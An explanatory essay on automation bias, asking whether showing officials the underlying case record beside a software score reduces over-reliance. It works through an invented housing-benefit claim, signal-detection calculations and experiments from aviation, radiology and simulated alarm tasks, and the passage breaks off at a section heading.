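# Showing decision-makers the case record alongside the AI's output: does it reduce over-reliance?

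## What does it mean to show the record beside the output, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Many organisations run a case through software before a person decides it. A radiologist gets a scan with a suspicious patch marked on it, a recruiter gets a ranked list of applicants, and a benefits officer gets a fraud score. The person still makes the decision and answers for it. But software makes mistakes, and people sometimes accept them. One remedy is to show the decision-maker the material the software worked from alongside its conclusion, so that they can catch its mistakes.

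In an invented example, Maria Lind applies for housing support after leaving a job at a bakery. Software processes her file and returns a risk score of 87 out of 100, with a recommendation to suspend payment for undeclared income. The file holds her claim form, three months of bank statements, a payroll entry for money the bakery paid her in March, and a letter from the bakery's manager. In it, the manager confirms that Lind left on 28 February and that the March payment was for unused holiday, which does not count against her under the scheme's rules. The letter was among the software's inputs but barely changed the score. An officer who sees only the score and the recommendation will probably stop money that Lind ought to get, but reading the letter would give the officer a good reason not to suspend payment.

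The form, the statements, the payroll entry and the letter make up the case record, which is the input material about one case before the software interprets it. In other settings the record is an image, an interview transcript or a set of sensor readings. Engineers often call it raw data, although people have already shaped it by filling in the form and choosing what to scan. The score and the recommendation are the output. Many systems also generate an explanation of why they gave that output. Here it might read "main factor: wages received after stated end of employment". An officer could read an accurate explanation of the score and still not know about the letter.

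Verification means checking the output against the record before acting on it. How much checking an alert needs depends partly on the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. If officers investigate 100 flagged claims and find undeclared income in 60, the positive predictive value is 60%. Such a flag is useful, but the other 40 claimants did nothing wrong.

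### Five ways to arrange the two

An agency that buys the scoring software still has to decide what goes on the officer's screen, and when. There are five basic arrangements.

- Output alone. The officer sees "87, suspend" and a button to confirm. No amount of diligence will turn up the letter.
- Record on request. The score fills the screen and a link opens the file. The letter is one click away, or one click and ninety pages.
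- Side by side. The score and the documents appear together, so looking costs a movement of the eyes, at least if the right page is the one on display.
- Record first, output later, also known as a record-first workflow. The officer reads the file, forms a view of the claim, and only then sees the 87.
- Organised evidence with no conclusion. The software sets the March payroll entry next to the manager's letter, because both concern the same payment, and gives no score at all. The officer does the judging, though the software's choice of what to put together can still steer it.

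Real systems mix showing the record with showing only the output. An agency might show the file beside every high score and only the score for the rest. That choice matters because the software also misses cases it should have scored high.

### Automation bias

These arrangements are meant to address what research on cockpits and clinics calls automation bias, the use of an automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka separates two kinds of error that it produces. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction or warning, either without checking it against other information or in spite of that information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

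The officer who suspends Lind's payment makes the first kind of error. Suppose the next claim in the queue scores 4 and raises no alert, but the bank statements show the claimant collecting rent every month on a second flat. An officer who approves that claim without reading the record makes an omission error. Reading the record could have prevented either error, but a low score, unlike an alert, gives the officer nothing to check and no reason to open the file.

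Researchers also distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones. Under-reliance gets less attention. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, observe that almost none of the studies that blame automation bias on excessive trust mention the opposite tendency. Other research documents it as algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err discount its advice even where it outperforms them. Any test of a new display has to count both kinds of error, because a display that led officers to reject every score would eliminate over-reliance but also discard every correct alert.

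Under the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use, an error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the output. An officer who sees only "87, suspend" and wrongly follows it makes a mistake, but hasn't neglected any available evidence. If the agency also provides the case file, the same decision can count as automation bias. Showing the record therefore gives officers the means to catch an error, but also makes them answerable for missing it.

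The definition of "access" therefore matters, and Jovchevski and colleagues ask for more than a link on a screen. They consider evidence accessible when someone with the expertise of the role, making the best possible effort, could recognise that it contradicts the output. Evidence does not qualify if reaching it would be unreasonably burdensome. If Lind's letter is on page 212 and the agency allows four minutes a claim, an officer who misses it has not shown automation bias, because the agency has not given the officer access to the letter, even if it promised access in its procurement documents.

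### The engine-fire simulation

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a much-cited demonstration in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a four-leg trip, some with a paper checklist and some with one of two electronic ones. The manual electronic version required crews to acknowledge each item, while the automatic version sensed which items were complete and marked them without the crew's acknowledgement.

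On the last leg, just after take-off, the experimenters staged a bird strike. An engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines lost performance, and the instruments showed that the right-hand engine was in much worse condition. The crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine, and which one. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) report in *Electronic Checklists* that 75% of crews using the automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using the paper one.

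Jovchevski and colleagues report these figures as shares of pilots, while Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the 75% as a share of crews. The correct unit is crews. The study is a vivid illustration, but it is very small. It split twelve crews among three checklists, four to each, so the famous comparison is three crews against one. If the checklist had no effect and four of those eight crews were going to err anyway, 17 of the 70 ways to distribute the errors would put three or more in the automatic group, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about a quarter of the time. An experienced pilot who watched from the jump seat also rated the automatic-checklist crews best of the three groups on communication and decision-making.

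In the terms of the benefit claim, the instruments were the record and the automated display was the output. Every crew could see the instruments, including the paper crews, so the simulation does not measure how much worse they would have done without the record. It does show that crews can have the record in front of them and still make the error it contradicts. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information when it encourages them to rely on its display of the system's state instead of the system itself. They reached the same conclusion about crews who worked from memory, without any automation. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft.

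Aviation Today describes the same pattern in a later simulation, where nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire.

### Saving effort or trusting too much

Jovchevski and colleagues sort the research on why a trained pilot would pass over a working instrument into two accounts. On the cognitive-heuristic account, people try to save mental effort. Scanning gauges is work, and the computer has usually done it already, so they use its message as a shortcut. On the overtrust account, people think the system is more competent than it is, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them before.

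The two are hard to tell apart by watching someone follow bad advice, and researchers do not always separate them. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and the same article lists deference to the computer as an authority figure among the causes. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give attention the central role but also describe the bias as a response to overtrust. They found it in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

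Skitka tried to distinguish between the explanations. If people err because they never check the gauges, showing them the gauge readings and the computer's message with equal prominence should eliminate the bias. The bias should persist if they see the gauges but discount them. Seventy students read a scenario modelled on the engine-fire case, in which the computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, while the gauges show engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student then made 18 choices between following the computer and following the gauges. For each choice, Skitka stated how reliable each source was (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether an airport was near. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1.

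The average was 0.01, so on average the students favored neither source. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04, although in those the students tended to favor whichever source recommended taking action. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mostly from failing to check.

This is decent evidence for the effort account, but the scenarios made the students' task easier than real casework. The students were given the gauge readings and knew the reliability of each source to the percentage point, whereas a benefits officer never learns how often letters from bakery managers are right. The average of zero also hides differences between students. In the aeroplane scenario, scores clustered on either side of zero, with one group leaning towards the computer and another towards the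 gauges, so some people may well overtrust the computer while others undertrust it.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding from Skitka's other work that suggests how both accounts could be partly right. When all the relevant data were easy to see, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would comply with advice that the data contradicted. When the data were harder to access, vigilance and effort mattered far more than belief. If that holds outside the laboratory, the screen layout partly determines which problem an agency has. An officer would leave Lind's letter unread behind a link because opening it is a chore. Showing the letter beside the score would remove that chore but leave the officer's trust in the software unchanged.

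### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person relies on a wrong output, or on a misleading lack of output, without consulting the available evidence against it. For example, an officer suspends Lind's payment without opening the file. In the strong form, a person considers that evidence and follows the output anyway. Another officer might open the file, read the manager's letter and think the March money is probably holiday pay, but still suspend the payment because the software is usually right.

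The authors' own interest is moral. They regard failing to open the file as negligence. If someone reads the letter but overrules it in favour of the AI's output, they call that epistemic deference. They define this as treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever people rely on a system beyond what it can actually do, however unsure of themselves they feel. They are replying to the objection that the strong form may not be a bias at all, since deferring would be sensible if the second officer had little confidence in their own reading of payroll documents and long experience of the software being right. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't very confident. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from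 data with too few gig workers in it, but still defers to its high-risk label.

The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who knows of a specific weakness in the system that is relevant to this applicant. It is less convincing when the decision-maker has no such knowledge. Following a source that is right more often than the decision-maker is a good policy, even though it will sometimes produce errors, and one bad outcome does not show that the policy was biased. The strong form is therefore real but harder to diagnose than the weak one, because it requires examining a series of cases, including those in which deferring helped.

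Even so, this distinction is the most useful one for judging whether to show people the record. Access to the record can correct the weak form only if people look at it, and the strong form only if they also give weight to what they find. Experiments have found both failures. Some medical students checked too little of the information that would have exposed wrong prescribing advice, and some pathologists abandoned their own correct estimates after seeing an AI's. An agency that audits its officers by logging who opened the file would catch the first of Lind's two officers but miss the second.

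Some deference fits neither form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite doctors who risk being marked as overprescribers if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system. Such a doctor may disbelieve the output entirely but comply to avoid being marked, and better access to the patient's record will not help with that.

### From access to a changed decision

For the manager's letter to save Lind's payment, four conditions must be met in order: the officer must (1) have time to read the letter and be able to find the relevant page, (2) look at it, (3) understand that "accrued leave" accounts for the March money, and (4) let it change the decision. The third step falls between weak and strong bias, since a person can read a document attentively and miss that it contradicts the score. The fourth does not guarantee a better result. If the letter were forged and the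 score correct, an officer who let the letter change the decision would be under-relying on the software.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose 100 officers have proper access to Lind's genuine letter, 60% look at it, 90% of those understand it, and half of those who understand it change their decision. Then 27 officers pay the claim (100 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5), and 73 suspend it despite having access to the letter. If the agency got every officer to look and the later rates stayed the same, 45 would pay. If instead 60% still looked but the agency got everyone who understood the letter to act on it, 54 would pay.

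## How much weight should each get when a person sees both?

An officer who has read the manager's letter still has to decide how much it should count against a score of 87. To judge whether the officer gives the score too much weight, we need some idea of the right weight. In simplified cases, we can calculate that weight statistically from how well the officer and the software each assess files and how much they tend to make the same mistakes.

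### The best that two readings can do

Signal detection theory, the usual statistical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, describes an officer's skill with a single number. It assumes that each claim gives the officer an impression of how suspicious it looks. These impressions form a bell curve around one value for honest claims and around a higher value for claims with undeclared income. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the officer is guessing. The larger d' is, the fewer claims fall in the overlap, where mistakes happen. Sensitivity is separate from strictness, so two officers with the same d' can differ in how readily they suspend payments.

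If honest and dishonest claims are equally common and the cut-off is halfway between the peaks, the officer with d' = 1 decides 69.1% of claims correctly, and software with d' = 2 decides 84.1% correctly.

Call the officer's sensitivity h and the software's a, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If the honest claims that look worst to the officer are also the ones the software scores too high, r is well above zero. The best sensitivity anyone could reach by combining the two readings is then

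d'² = (h² + a² − 2rha) / (1 − r²)

With h = 1, a = 2 and unrelated errors (r = 0), this comes to 1 + 4 = 5, so d' is about 2.24 and accuracy is 86.8%. The officer is much less accurate than the software but still adds nearly three percentage points, because their errors are unrelated.

When r = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and the bottom is 0.75, so d'² is 4. The best possible d' is therefore 2, the same as the software's alone. The ideal weight on the officer's reading is proportional to h − ra, which is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, because the officer's reading is statistically equivalent to half the software's reading plus unrelated noise.

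| Who decides, and how | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | Errors correlated (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Software alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Ideal combination | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| Officer weights the sources as if their errors were unrelated | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Officer weights the sources equally | 85.6% | 80.7% |

In the right-hand column, an officer who combines the sources sensibly but overlooks their shared errors is less accurate than the software alone. So is an officer who simply averages the sources. Both also spend time on the review, which the formula leaves out.

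The officer's reading stops adding anything when r reaches h/a, so better software lowers the bar. Against software with d' = 4, a correlation of 0.25 is enough to make the same officer redundant. Even with unrelated errors, the officer would raise accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.0%. (Beyond the break-even point the ideal weight turns negative, and the officer's reading becomes useful again as a gauge of the shared error, to be subtracted. It is hard to imagine anyone doing this with a case file.)

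### Counting the same evidence twice

The damage in the right-hand column comes from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large it can be with a medical example. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of the patients who have it, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of those who don't. A positive from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, two positives mean an 83.1% chance. But if both are reacting to the same smudge on the same scan, so that they always flag the same patients, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will greatly overestimate it.

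Amin and colleagues use an overlap coefficient to represent the share of the software's evidence that the person already has. They assume the person wrongly treats the output as independent evidence. When the overlap is below one half, the output improves the person's decisions, however weak the software is. When it is above one half, the output helps only if the software is above a certain quality, and weak software makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without it.

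The model also implies that showing the record can make estimates less accurate. Suppose an officer must estimate a claimant's undeclared income, scaled so that its variance across claimants is 1, and the software's estimate also has an error variance of 1. An officer who sees only the output should move halfway from the average claimant to the software's figure, which gives a mean squared error of 0.50. Now suppose the officer also gets the file, works through the same documents, arrives at the same figure, and treats it as independent confirmation. Two independent estimates would justify moving two-thirds of the way, so the officer does that, and the error rises to 0.56. The officer has become more confident without learning anything from the file. Total overlap is an extreme case, but an agency comes close to it when it asks staff to re-read the software's inputs in the same way that the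 software read them.

Lind's letter is different because the software barely used it. Suppose 60% of claims scoring 87 involve undeclared income. If the software had weighed letters like hers correctly, the same rate would hold for claims that scored 87 despite such a letter, and an officer who lowered the risk estimate because of the letter would be counting it twice. If most of those claims turn out to be honest, the software has underused the letters and the officer should lower the estimate. An agency can check which is true using outcomes from past investigations, but an officer looking at one file can't tell unless someone has explained how the software treats letters.

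The case record is most useful when it contains something the software misread or never received. Overrides by judges and caseworkers likewise improve on a score only when they respond to something the software missed.

### Even an ideal reader follows most wrong outputs

The calculation also affects how to count over-reliance. Suppose the officer again has d' = 1 and makes errors unrelated to the software's, but the software now gives only a yes or no, which is right 84.1% of the time. A "yes" then favours undeclared income by about 5.3 to 1. The officer should overrule it only if the file favours the opposite conclusion by more than 5.3 to 1, and a weak reader rarely gets evidence that strong from a file.

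Out of 1,000 claims, the software gets 159 wrong. An officer who weighs everything perfectly will overrule about 19 of those, along with 13 of the 841 it got right, for a net gain of six or seven correct decisions. This ideal officer still follows 88% of the wrong outputs, so someone auditing only the software's mistakes would report severe automation bias. If the officer's own reading of the file is as accurate as the software's output, with a d' of 2, the ideal officer overrules 57% of wrong outputs instead of 12%.

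A single error is therefore poor evidence of strong automation bias. But the model may underestimate how useful real files are, because it treats evidence as varying smoothly in strength, whereas case files sometimes contain one document that settles the matter.

### Blue dots, orange dots and a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to the ideal in three experiments with 113 people recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged which colour dominated in squares of random blue and orange dots, where each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. A cover story described the squares as samples of a fictional mineral and the aid as a chemical test. On half of the scored trials the aid gave its answer first, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time (a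 d' of 3). They learned after every trial whether they had been right.

Participants always saw the image, which was the record, and the aid's answer was the output. By design, the aid's errors were unrelated to how confusing an image looked, so double-counting was impossible and the simple formula with r = 0 gave the ideal weights.

Participants got about 84% right alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have got 93% by copying the aid every time, so they did worse than the aid even though they had better information. Their unaided sensitivity of roughly 2 implies that ideally combining their own judgment with the aid's would have got them to about 96%.

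Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with the predictions of seven statistical models, each describing a strategy for combining the two judgements. The table shows the pooled difference between the sensitivity participants would have achieved with each strategy and the sensitivity they achieved.

| Strategy | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Average the two readings, with more weight on the better one | +1.00 |
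| Average the two readings equally | +0.92 |
| Require less evidence for the colour the aid names, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if both say blue | +0.46 |
| Leave everything to whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Only the coin toss did clearly worse than the participants. The 93% rule came closest to their sensitivity, but their answers leaned towards the aid much less than the rule implies, so they weren't following it.

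Participants required less evidence for a colour after the aid named it, which was a shift in the right direction but only about half the ideal size. A model based on this shifting threshold fitted the data well. So did a model in which each participant gives way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, with the shares spread evenly from never to always. The difference matters in practice because people who shift their threshold will still overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong, while people who give way at a fixed rate will overrule it equally often however strong their evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley find the shifting threshold more plausible, but their data don't distinguish between the two models.

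Adding strength ratings to the aid's answers made no difference. In two of the experiments, each answer came with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", where a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be right. Following the aid when the number was high would have helped, but the gain from the aid was 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments, against 0.55 in the one without ratings. Awarding people points for correct answers also did little.

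A task with dots and a made-up mineral is very different from work in a benefits office, but people fell even further short of the ideal in a more realistic task, searching luggage images (*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, 2022). In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied both the difficulty of a task and the reliability of the aid. Participants were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when following the aid would have helped most.

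### Too little weight, and in the wrong places

These experiments found under-reliance, which seems to conflict with the NASA finding that crews shut down the wrong engines. *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), helps reconcile the two. It pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews, headlines and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time.

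In about a third of cases, the person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct. They had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

Per 100 cases, people and the AI disagreed in 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. At those rates, people ended up right in about 17 of the 34. They would have been right in 21 if they had always deferred to the AI, and in 13 if they had never deferred. They relied on the AI too little overall but still adopted some of its mistakes. The record therefore only helps if it lets people tell which outputs are wrong. Lowering their overall trust in the AI would just move them from 17 correct answers towards 13.

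### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In most real work, the person and the software use some of the same material, so the person can count the same evidence twice. The most informative experiment on this is in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists were recruited to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

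The experimenters showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each finding, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this. The history therefore gave them information that the AI did not have.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 per condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that their memory of it would fade. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues see how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed after seeing the AI's number.

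The study measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the history. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have scored 0.88.

On average, the radiologists got none of that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the experts'. Seeing the history moved their estimates 4.0% closer to the experts'. It helped about equally with and without the AI, which suggests that it gave radiologists new information without making them better at using the AI's output.

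The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's prediction improved readings when it gave a finding a very low probability, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It worsened them when it was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who combined information correctly could always disregard an unhelpful prediction, so the losses mean that radiologists were combining information wrongly.

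Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own view and to the AI. The calculation uses odds, and the ideal weight on each is 1. The estimates were 0.88 for the radiologist's own view and 0.26 for the AI. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of a finding at 20%, then see an AI output that is ten times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If the output were independent of what the radiologist had seen, the probability should rise to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 35%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update on AI recommendations, also found that they gave the AI too little weight.

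According to the model that best fitted their reports, the radiologists also treated the AI's number as unrelated to their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. This can push a judgement in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist may have seen a hazy patch and already raised the estimate because of it. If the AI then gives 40%, that may be reassuring, since a patch like that usually gets a higher number, even though 40% might alarm someone who hadn't seen the X-ray. In the experiment, radiologists who saw AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when an ideal reader would have lowered them.

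Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap between the case record and the AI's output would lead a person to adjust in the wrong direction. Accuracy fell in those readings when the AI's number was shown.

Giving the AI little weight is a poor way to allow for the information it shares with the radiologist, because the right allowance differs from patient to patient, and the AI's weight stayed well below 1 (0.25 and 0.53) even in the models that accounted for shared information. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy would assign most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to the two together.

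One weakness of these results is that they treat expert opinion as the correct answer. The experts had read the history, so participants who had also read it were bound to agree with them somewhat more, whether or not the history made them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several alternative standards, but these also rest on readers' opinions. The benefit of the history is also small. The evidence that radiologists misused the AI is stronger, because it comes from patterns within the readings that simple distrust of the AI cannot explain.

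Still, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, though years of experience did not predict which ones. According to Martin's (2026) reanalysis of the data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. That fits the formula, since weighting two sources properly requires knowing the quality of both.

People may also learn with practice how much weight to give the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have been correcting the under-reliance seen in the experiments or becoming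 complacent, and agreement rates alone don't show which.

### Finding what the record adds

An agency can measure how much the information used by its staff and its software overlaps. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. The agency first estimates how well an ideal reasoner could have decided past cases with known outcomes from the existing decisions alone. It then repeats the estimate with one more piece of information, such as the AI's output or a feature of the record. The improvement is the value of the information that the existing decisions had not used.

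In one experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two almost equally accurate AIs. One AI had used only features that participants could understand, like floor area and year of construction. The other had also used two features whose labels and scales the experimenters had disguised, so that people could make little sense of them. The AI with the extra information cut participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other, a slight difference in the predicted direction. The difference was much clearer when the screen also highlighted where the AI's information added to what people already knew, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. People evidently had trouble seeing for themselves which part of the output was new to them.

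Guo and colleagues also applied the method to videos that might be deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people had both the video and the AI's prediction, their judgements contained about 30%, so they did not use most of the information in the AI's predictions.

The same analysis showed which features of the videos people and the AI had each underused. People relied too little on flickering faces, which the AI had largely taken into account. The AI relied less than people did on whether the video showed someone with dark skin. A benefits agency could similarly list the documents that help predict outcomes even after the score is known. If that list included letters from former employers, they should appear on the screen beside the score of 87, ahead of the bank statements that the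 software has already read correctly.

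## Do people look at the record when they can?

The manager's letter helps Lind only if the officer opens the file, and opening it takes time. Suppose reading a file takes 5 minutes, and putting right a wrongly suspended payment takes 60. If reading the file always exposes the error, it pays whenever the chance of an error is above 5/60, or 8.3%. If it exposes only half of the errors, the break-even point doubles to 16.7%. In general, checking pays when

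p > c / (k × L)

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the time a check takes, k is the share of errors a check catches and L is the time an error costs.

Better software lowers the error rate p, so people have less reason to look. Suppose reading the file catches every error. If the software gets 9% of claims wrong, reading the files for 100 claims takes 500 minutes and saves 540 minutes of repairs. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 8%, the repairs take only 480 minutes, so it is faster to read nothing. Eight errors per 100 claims then reach claimants, up from zero. The total time still falls from 500 minutes to 480, so an officer who stops reading is making a reasonable choice.

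That changes if other people bear some of the burden of errors. Lind goes without money, and an appeals team does much of the repair work. If the officer bears only half the time lost to an error, the officer's own break-even point is an error rate of 16.7%. With software that is wrong 17% of the time, the officer reads every file, which takes 500 minutes per 100 claims. With software that is wrong 16% of the time, the officer stops reading the files and the errors take up 960 minutes, so the more accurate software nearly doubles the total time lost.

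Dell'Acqua reaches a similar conclusion in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the paper's formal model, better AI weakens people's incentive to stay attentive, so a stronger algorithm can produce worse joint results than a weaker one. To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Big Think, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged less accurately than those with the weaker one.

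The calculation also leaves out what people learn by checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) accepts that people can sensibly copy an assistant they have always found right. But it proposes that they may learn less about how to judge for themselves than they would from an assistant known to make mistakes.

### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 students in all, that measured how often people check when they can. Each student ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. Containers of product passed a checkpoint, where an alarm system showed a red light if it classified the contents as faulty and a green light if not. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Between containers, the student did subtraction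 problems to work out how much of each chemical to order. A correct decision about a container earned two points, and either kind of mistake lost two. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and students were paid according to their points.

The alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers but also went off for 40% of good ones. Its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) depends on how common faults are. If 5 containers in 100 are faulty, the system gives 4 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so about 10% of its alarms are correct. If 81 in 100 are faulty, about 90% are correct. Manzey and colleagues varied only the fault rate to create five groups, whose alarms were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer to mark their mistakes, and then saw the system's exact record.

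In experiment 1, 56 students had no information except the lights. Those whose alarms were 70% or 90% correct acted on almost all of them. Among the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 eventually ignored at least nine alarms in ten. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, but here it was mostly sensible. If 30% of alarms are correct and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, ignoring them all gives the right answer 70% of the time. Another 16 students acted on some alarms and ignored others, which makes little sense without a way to tell them apart. When 30% of alarms are correct, acting on a random 30% of them gives the right answer only 58% of the time.

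In experiment 2, another 80 students could check a container by opening a menu, picking the container and waiting two seconds for an image of the heat inside it, which always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't work on their orders.

This access nearly stopped students from ignoring alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms were correct 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second half of the experiment, and none ignored nine in ten. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% correct alarms, where students mostly sent containers for rework without checking.

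The students with the worst alarms therefore made the best decisions. The table compares their results with the best anyone could do without looking, by ignoring every alarm when most are false and obeying every alarm when most are correct.

| Share of alarms that were correct | Right decisions about alarms, best policy without looking | Right decisions about alarms, students who could check |
|---|---|---|
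| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

When 90% of alarms were correct, students who could check the raw data did slightly worse than if they had obeyed every alarm. Checking always gave the right answer and obeying was right 90% of the time, so they must have ignored some alarms without checking them. Access to the raw data helped most when only 50% of alarms were correct, because without it students could do no better than chance.

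### Too much checking and too little

Checking had a price. In the three groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in experiment 1. Those 14 orders were worth 21 points. For students with 30% correct alarms, checking was still a bargain. They faced about 47 alarms per 100 containers and got roughly 12 more of them right than they would have by ignoring them all, a gain of about 47 points. With 10% correct alarms, the gain was only about 13 points, so those students would probably have earned more by ignoring every alarm. (This is a rough comparison, since it applies the average loss to each group and the two experiments used different students.)

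Students had as much reason to skip the check when 10% of alarms were correct as when 90% were. Ignoring every alarm in the first case, or obeying every alarm in the second, would have been wrong one time in ten, with the same penalty. Yet students in the 10% group checked, while those in the 90% group obeyed without checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that missing a fault in a chemical plant may have felt worse than reworking a good container. They also suggest that people may find a mistake easier to accept when they made it by following a system than by ignoring one.

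If a fraud flag is usually right, officers have little reason to check it and may also feel safer following it. This harms claimants like Lind who are wrongly flagged.

Experiment 3 made checking slower by requiring another 60 students to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less overall, but the pattern across the groups hardly changed, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

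Experiment 4 instead kept another 60 students busier with a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to replace coolant, which took at least 40 seconds each time. Students whose alarms were correct 70% of the time now mostly obeyed them without checking. Those whose alarms were correct 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response only in the groups whose alarms were correct 30% or 50% of the time.

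According to the formula, students should check less when each check takes longer or when they have other work to do, since checking takes time away from that work. In the study, adding another task reduced checking much more than adding six seconds to each check. If that carries over to offices, a benefits agency would get more files read by cutting caseloads than by making its document viewer a little faster. Each group had only 12 students, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

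Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, compared simple alarms with graded ones, which show how likely they are to be correct and so could help people decide when to check. The researchers found no benefit from the grading when they made checking more burdensome.

The plant probably encouraged checking more than casework does, because the heat image was always correct and conclusive. Students knew that eight seconds of checking would give them a definite answer, while an officer who opens a ninety-page file has no such guarantee. But acting on an alarm took a single click, which made it unusually easy to obey without checking the image.

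### When the software raises no alarm

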